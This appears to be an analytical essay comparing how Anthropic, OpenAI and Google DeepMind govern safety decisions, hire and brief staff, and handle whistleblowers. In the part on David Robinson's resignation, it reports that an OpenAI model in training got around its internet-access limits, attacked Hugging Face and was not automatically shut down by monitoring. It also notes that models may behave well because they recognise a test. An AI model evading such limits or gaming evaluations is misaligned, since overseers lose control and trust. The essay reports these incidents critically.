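Anthropic's legal form would at least protect directors who refused a profitable release. As a public benefit corporation, it must also consider the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), compares this with Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the offer was so high that directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they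 had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. However, they decide how much weight to give the public, and in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders can sue them over that decision.

### Is the Trust too weak?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. But a later post on the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, finds that Anthropic cannot take away the Trust's power while the Trust's special stock exists, and that only the Trust can decide to convert that stock. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) also found nothing in the charter in force before the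 listing that lets shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules give a deciding vote to roughly the same groups that defeated OpenAI's board. Altman won there because senior colleagues and staff sided with him against the directors.

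In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and says it deliberately lets large supermajorities of stockholders alter it without the trustees' consent, in case the design turns out to be wrong. The required majorities rise as the Trust gains power. Anthropic also says it has insulated the trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. Having some override is reasonable, since a trust that nobody could correct would also be dangerous, but this doesn't answer the complaint that outsiders can't see how easy the override is to use. In October 2026, a month before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the terms that govern the Trust as undisclosed.

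The Trust has also been slow to use the power it clearly has. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and by early October it had not replaced him. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others, even though the Trust had the right to a majority. loops notes that the charter gives the chief executive, Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie.

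Anthropic's Trust had four trustees in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). They were Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. None made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

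A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid opposing its leaders, even if he owns no shares. The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

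### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, the lab must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that reaches one of these levels. The lab can't make the model generally available until an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The framework gives three examples of such a body, joined by "and/or". Two are councils inside Google DeepMind, one for safety and responsibility in general and one for the risks of very advanced AI. The third is Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework doesn't specify which one decides if they disagree.

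The lab has updated the framework since then, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. They asked the lab to name an executive risk officer and state clearly who decides. Senior insiders have led the lab's two internal councils. Co-founder Shane Legg led the one on advanced AI in 2025, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the other.

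Above them are Demis Hassabis, then Sundar Pichai, then Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of its votes, so control is about as concentrated as at Anthropic. But Alphabet is an ordinary company, with no trust or foundation over it and no public purpose that its directors must weigh. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down.

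Being part of a large company may make a lab safer. Google's compliance staff work outside the lab and have a search and advertising business to protect, so they may be more willing to refuse a launch than colleagues who spent a year building the model. It is unknown whether they have ever refused one. Google DeepMind has had no public fight like OpenAI's, which could mean that its process works or that nobody inside has challenged a decision.

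### Which powers have they used?

| Power | Who holds it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI's board | November 2023, reversed within days |
| Choose most of the directors | Anthropic's Trust | Yes, though one seat stood empty for months |
| Halt a release against management's wishes | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None made public |
| Reject a model's safety case | Google DeepMind's councils | None made public |
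| Hold back a model | Executives at each lab | Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026 |
| Order a released model suspended | US government | Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 |

Only the last two rows contain a known case of someone keeping a model from the public. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for an unrestricted release. This is evidence of caution, since the company gave up sales, at least for a while. But management made the decision, and there is no sign that the Trust or the board had to insist on it.

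Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and used export controls. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Neither company's governance documents mention this power. The department is the only outsider known to have stopped a frontier release, and it did so without using any of the structures the labs built for that purpose.

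The committees may be useful even though none is known to have vetoed a release. Executives may fix a model early because they expect a refusal, so the committee would rarely need to refuse anything. But a committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases their reviewers delayed or changed each year, without revealing anything about the models.

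## How do the labs hire, decide and share information?

Boards and safety committees deal with only a few of a lab's decisions. Staff make most of the rest, so it matters whom a lab hires, what it tells them and who chooses their projects. Anthropic works unusually hard to keep its staff agreed on the company's purpose. OpenAI gives small teams a lot of freedom and releases products quickly. Google DeepMind has moved many of its researchers from open-ended science to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. These descriptions are roughly right, but much of the detail comes from a handful of current and former employees.

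### Who gets hired

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the company's hiring. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might cost revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which would explain why the applicants' accounts differ. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced.

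Several applicants and former employees describe the interview, and Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had one "since day one". Their accounts are less clear about when the stock question began. Two former employees told Axios that it was not originally part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, show candidates being asked it in 2025. Anthropic may have added it as its shares became valuable and began to attract people who mainly wanted them.

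It is hard to know how well the question works. One Blind user told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates who read that post will know what to say, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The pledge a recruiter proposed to Vendrov in 2022, to give away two-thirds of his equity, was a better test of sincerity because keeping it would have cost him money. The question probably deters some people who care mostly about pay, but it could also deter people who would argue with the company's leaders. 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a Washington Post profile, reports that Dario Amodei's own ideas are an important consideration in job interviews. If so, Anthropic may be turning away some of the critics it needs.

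People also join labs for reasons other than idealism. Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Looking back, Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join Anthropic.

Anthropic doesn't negotiate over pay, according to a person who described the process to Axios. It gives its technical staff a single job title, "member of technical staff", which OpenAI also uses for many of its researchers and engineers. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's seven founders took equal stakes. These practices leave people less to compete over. The pay rule might set Anthropic apart. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering enormous sums to researchers at other labs, Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers, while Mark Chen, OpenAI's research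 chief, told his staff that the company was "recalibrating comp".

Google DeepMind used to attract academics by letting them work on long-term scientific problems. A former engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that those who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and suddenly had to build products. More careful hiring would not have prevented this mismatch, because the lab changed after they arrived. Anthropic could have the same problem with people who joined a small, worried company in 2022 and now work for a very large public one.

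### What staff are told

Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. Nobody else has confirmed this estimate, but there is good evidence for the activities he describes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that twice a month he brings a three- or four-page document and talks to the company for an hour about products, geopolitics and the AI industry. Staff call these talks Dario Vision Quests. He also answers questions on Slack, the company's messaging system, and tries to avoid what he calls "corpo speak". A Washington Post profile, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes the same talks, along with essays and long memos.

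Amodei says he can no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he tries to make sure the people who decide without him share his aims. This is a sensible way to run a fast-growing company, but if he is wrong about something important, thousands of people may be wrong in the same way.

Investors have also complained about this. The Information, a technology news site, published a report on Amodei in August 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Others said he ignored even experienced technology executives on major threats to the company, such as its dispute with the Pentagon. A chief executive who put safety first would sometimes have to ignore investors, who have money at stake in these decisions. Their complaints show that he is hard for outsiders to persuade, but not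 whether his own staff can change his mind.

Amodei also claims that everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason", but this is hard to reconcile with other accounts. A source told Axios that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Nolan's November report on Anthropic describes a clash between effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and people hoping to profit from the listing. Amodei was speaking nine months before the listing, so some of the trust may have declined since.

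Anthropic talks openly about strategy but keeps its technical work secret. The Information reported that when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI was encouraging people to share their research. Vendrov says Anthropic now has "many silos and secrets", though he left in 2023.

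Two journalists formed opposite impressions of how Anthropic treats outsiders. Lewis-Kraus could visit only two of its ten floors in San Francisco, and somebody escorted him to the bathroom. Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, describes a May 2026 developer conference in London where reporters could wander around and talk to researchers. He had spoken to more of Anthropic's technical staff in a few months than he had met at Google through official channels in years. The accounts are compatible, because an office full of unreleased models needs tighter security than a conference, and Lewis-Kraus first visited a year before the London event.

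OpenAI has a similar mixture of openness and secrecy, according to *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), the fullest insider account of its daily work. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the data company Segment, published it soon after leaving OpenAI, where he worked from May 2024 to June 2025. He remembered receiving only about ten emails in that time, because almost everything happened on Slack, where senior executives joined in. But Slack workspaces had different permissions, the company guarded its revenue figures closely, and he often read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone had announced it internally. This is one person's account, but he says he left without a grievance, and he criticises the company as well as praising it.

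The biggest known change at Google DeepMind is to its rules on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI work. Researchers found it harder to publish studies that might help competitors or expose weaknesses in Google's products. The lab replied that it was still committed to publishing and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

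Holding back a training method for six months slows other scientists somewhat, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret for longer. Discouraging papers about product weaknesses is worse, because users and outside safety researchers may need to know about those weaknesses. The reporting doesn't show how many such papers the lab blocked.

### How projects start

When French-Owen asked about OpenAI's roadmap for the next quarter, he learned that there wasn't one. People with a good idea could start work on it, and others joined if it looked promising. Before OpenAI committed to Codex, its coding agent, three or four groups had built their own prototypes. A team of about seventeen then took the product from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. Some of the prototypes were wasted effort, but OpenAI didn't have to guess which version would work.

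French-Owen worked on a project that succeeded, so he may have seen this system at its best. Altman can override the system. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" and told staff to delay several other products and improve ChatGPT.

A project that will never attract customers depends much more on support from a lab's leaders. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year, from half a dozen sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He joined Anthropic within weeks, which gave him an interest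 in how the two labs compare, but he isn't the only source for the missing computing power.

Claude Code, Anthropic's most important product, began in much the same way as Codex, even though Anthropic is supposed to be the more focused company. Boris Cherny, an engineer, built an early version as an experiment in 2024, and Anthropic released it after colleagues took to using it. Manthorpe credits Claude Code with turning Anthropic from a promising start-up into a global company. A common purpose may help people at Anthropic agree on which experiments to back, but there is no good public evidence on how often it leads Anthropic to drop a project that OpenAI would have kept.

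Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. Its researchers used to choose their own projects, but managers have now focused them on a single one. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that falling morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and large offers from rivals had contributed to recent departures. Some researchers also thought that work on improving and selling Gemini was displacing the kind of science the lab used to do.

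AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the clearest example. It won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists behind the original paper over the previous year. Some moved to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, and others to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, so not all of them went to Gemini. The lab is also gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. Google has narrowed the lab's work considerably but hasn't turned all of it into a product team.

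The move towards products has changed who runs the lab. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai put the team that builds the Gemini app under Hassabis, so one organisation made both the model and the app. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control and became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over operations. He was already Google's chief AI architect, a job created to get the lab's models into Google's products faster. His promotion probably confirms the lab's existing direction, though it is too early to judge whether he decides differently from Hassabis.

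### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases systems in steps, watches what goes wrong and improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It has made a serious argument for this approach, which critics sometimes treat as an excuse for haste. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that gradual releases give people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it. They would not have that time if a lab worked in secret and then released one enormously powerful system.

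Public use also reveals problems that developers would not have thought to test for. OpenAI had worried that people would use its language models for political disinformation. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse it found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. Longer internal testing would probably have focused on the wrong problem.

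Other industries also learned about safety by trial and error. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. A lab that released nothing until it fully understood its models might wait decades while less careful rivals went ahead.

The argument works best when a failure is small, easy to notice and possible to repair. The GPT-4o update that flattered users fits this description, since people complained almost immediately and OpenAI could withdraw it. Altman accepted in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing systems could shift, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

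### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson thinks the time for trial and error has passed. He resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic that October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, including the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports on twelve frontier models.

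Robinson mainly argues that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His chief example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Even after OpenAI tightened its controls, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation, as saying there is a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson argues that if Christiano is right, developers may not get another attempt after a mistake, so they have to come close to getting it right the first time.

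A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and large airports, which plan slowly and have "layers of redundancy" so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He writes that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also wants better science before anyone builds much more capable models. The industry has only coarse measures of whether a model's values match human ones, and a model may behave well because it has recognised a test.

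Robinson calls his former OpenAI colleagues smart and hard-working, and blames the culture they work in. He says they were "so busy sprinting" from launch to launch that they rarely had time to consider big changes. He doesn't expect the company to fix this by itself, and concludes that a large part of the answer is stronger outside incentives for safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was strengthening security in its research and testing, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which supports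 part of his reply. But Pusateri didn't address Robinson's point about who works at OpenAI, or explain when trial and error would become too dangerous.

Some readers accused Robinson of finding his conscience after making his money, and wanted people who resign in this way to disclose how much stock they hold. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said he alone decided to speak out. His stock would not make his argument wrong. A better reason for caution is that much of his account of life inside OpenAI is one person's testimony, and he could easily have missed a former aviation engineer in a company of several thousand people. French-Owen, who has no obvious reason to help Robinson, also describes a company that moves very fast. French-Owen found that OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders might expect, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with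 biological weapons.

Robinson is right that repeated attempts will eventually produce a failure, but this is true of careful methods too. He oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. If each launch had a 5 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Careful planning would lower this figure, but not to zero. His case therefore depends on how bad the failures could be, and he and Christiano argue plausibly that some could not be repaired.

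The incidents Robinson describes are also weak evidence against iterative deployment, because they involved models in testing or training that OpenAI had not released. Postponing a public launch wouldn't have prevented them. Anthropic, which doesn't use OpenAI's slogan, admitted to accidentally disabling some of its own protections. Robinson's examples are stronger evidence against trial and error inside the lab. Altman's argument that the public needs time to adapt doesn't justify that practice, because the public isn't using unreleased models. Nuclear-style precautions would make most sense during testing and training, and OpenAI could adopt them while continuing to release finished models in steps.

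### Shipping at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has sometimes released models more slowly than it could have. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but, partly for fear of speeding up a race, didn't release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. In 2026 it limited access to Mythos. Manthorpe found that Anthropic's staff sometimes seemed afraid of sounding too positive about AI. When he told one researcher that he should have mentioned a possible benefit in their interview, the researcher replied, "That's not the Anthropic way."

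Anthropic's caution may cost it less than it appears to. Axios points out that nobody has shown that the company's stands on principle reduced its overall revenue. After Anthropic refused the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, Claude reached the top of the US app charts. But the company also gave way under pressure in 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training models beyond a certain capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. It blamed competition and the lack of regulation. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both struggling to balance safety research against building models that would win over developers.

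Google was the most reluctant of the three to release a chatbot. It had built a capable one, LaMDA, by 2021 but let few people outside the company use it, partly because executives worried about false or offensive answers and damage to Google's reputation. ChatGPT changed their minds, and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and had created a "green lane" to get products through its fairness reviews faster.

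Two months later, according to the same newspaper, two of Google's reviewers tried to stop the launch of Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, the director who received their assessment, changed it to play down the risks. She disputed this and said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the assessment. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Google was launching Bard as an experiment.

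## Can staff raise safety concerns without penalty?

Two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard, and outsiders know this mainly because people inside the company talked to a newspaper. Staff usually see a fault before executives, regulators or customers do. Whether they report it depends partly on the company's rules, but probably more on what happened to the last person who reported something. When the commanders of the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* held a ceremony for a seaman who had admitted losing a tool, the rest of the crew learned that it was safe to admit mistakes.

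AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed past cases in AI and the wider technology industry. In most of them, people raised the concern internally first, and they usually went outside only after that failed. A lab that handles internal reports badly should therefore expect more leaks. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone starts by telling their employer, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is especially dangerous.

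### What the labs promise in writing

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies 16 questions about whistleblowing in its 2026 survey. Google DeepMind replied that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the section, so its answers below come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it publishes | Its whole policy | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's code of conduct |
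| Does it protect former staff from retaliation? | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Can staff report the company for misleading outsiders about its AI? | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Do its contracts restrict public criticism? | Confidentiality clauses can; non-disparagement only by mutual agreement | No | Some clauses limit public disclosure |
| Questions it left unanswered in 2026 | None of importance | Deadlines for investigations | All of them |

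OpenAI's policy is the easiest to check. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without warning the company first. It handles safety concerns separately from misconduct reports. For safety concerns, a compliance team consults experts, then either concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter or passes it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is not a formal investigation. OpenAI promises to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days and give an update within 30, but sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab, but points out that it offers no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.

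Anthropic has published a narrow but detailed whistleblowing policy and keeps a second, broader one private. The published policy lets staff ask informally about a possible breach before they report it. Under the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was a co-founder at the time, unless they concerned the officer's own conduct.

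The labs differ most on protecting staff who go to the press. All three told the institute that they fully protect staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail, and the question gave journalists as an example. OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct and mentions only in an appendix on EU law that going to the media may sometimes be protected. The institute's scorers then gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, based on a policy that the public can't read. They gave OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0.

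Overall, the institute scored Anthropic's policies at 5.7 out of 10, Google's at 5.6 and OpenAI's at 5.4, and these differences are too small to mean anything. OpenAI's 0 for anonymous two-way reporting also looks like an error, because its policy describes a hotline through which the company can reply to someone without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6.

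None of the three scored anything for monitoring whether its system works. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign letter, says no major AI company publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Interviews with current and former staff suggested that many don't know, understand or trust their company's system. One interviewee said they didn't know the procedures well and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

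### What the law adds

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report lawbreaking to a government agency or inside their company, according to LawAI, a legal research group. But a lab can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The state's frontier AI act, SB 53, has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It protects certain employees who warn the authorities that a lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

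The act covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to everyone, which AIWI commends, but its policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the yearly notice of rights that the act requires. OpenAI may provide both in practice.

Neither of the two Californian laws protects someone who goes to a journalist or a private research group. Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, where British law sometimes protects disclosures to the press.

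### Agreements that kept people quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Vox reported in May that year that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

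Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that its contracts contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other.

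That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's other contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the contracts could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

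In the same month Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He wrote that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. OpenAI's terms were much worse, because people could lose pay they had already earned. But neither lab admitted to the practice until outsiders brought it up.

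In June 2024, between these two admissions, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while the one current Google DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, signed by name. Five people are too few to show much about either company, but OpenAI's staff had an obvious reason to be nervous.

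### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Mikita Balesni worked on keeping models "monitorable", so that people can check for bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and was trying to get several companies to commit to this. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

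OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

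In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, each answer a different accusation. By their account, Korbak followed the rules on talking to METR as they stood, but the company was still making up those rules during the investigation. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang, they say, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information.

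OpenAI's written policy partly supports the company. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct, and it protects outside reports only when they go to public authorities, which METR is not. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

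In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after checking it for secrets, and that the company was annoyed by a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Korbak and colleagues should therefore have known that sharing documents with outsiders was risky, even if many coworkers did it.

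But OpenAI had invited METR in, and Korbak's job was to talk to it. The Raising Concerns Policy doesn't specify how much an employee may tell an investigator the company has asked for help. If OpenAI had a clear rule on this, it could publish the rule without revealing anything about the three cases.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge whether the dismissals were fair. The company may have good evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the three researchers have an interest in defending their own account. Their claim that the dismissals frightened colleagues is plausible whether or not the dismissals were fair. Staff who can't tell what the three did wrong will probably avoid anything similar, including useful conversations with auditors. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, and it should do so even if all three dismissals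 were fair.

They also describe the earlier culture warmly, saying that until that week they could raise concerns and disagree openly. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter the company, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could speak freely internally for much of 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Three weeks earlier, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The thread had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Axios also reported that he gave up his equity to leave, which makes him easier to believe because he no longer profits if Anthropic does well.

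*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The resignation also led three senators who usually disagree about AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon later repeated his warning in testimony, according to a video report linked from CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

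Hubinger's reply is good evidence that senior staff at Anthropic can criticise the company in public. It is weaker evidence that criticism changes anything, because Amodei agreed and then set out a plan to keep building.

Comparing this case with OpenAI's dismissals also doesn't show that Anthropic is the more tolerant employer. Coxon attacked the direction of the whole industry, which Amodei often worries about himself. OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling secrets, and Anthropic might well fire someone for that too. General criticism seems possible at OpenAI as well, since Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of its employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A fairer comparison would need a case in which an Anthropic employee gave outsiders details of a specific fault in a model the company was about to sell.

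### Protests at Google

Google has a longer record of open dissent than either rival, though much of it concerns military contracts. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military work. Time reported three months later that the signatories had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

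Google has been harsher on protests that disrupt its offices. It fired about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel. The Future of Life Institute also lists an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage who told a British employment tribunal that Google had dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. Some of the institute's other entries for Google DeepMind have little to do with AI, such as a sales employee's claim about a manager's behaviour, which a judge dismissed.

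The closest parallel to OpenAI's case came from Google's research division, before the 2023 merger. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Two months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. At both companies, management said it was acting on security grounds, while supporters of the staff saw retaliation, so an outsider needs to see the evidence to judge.

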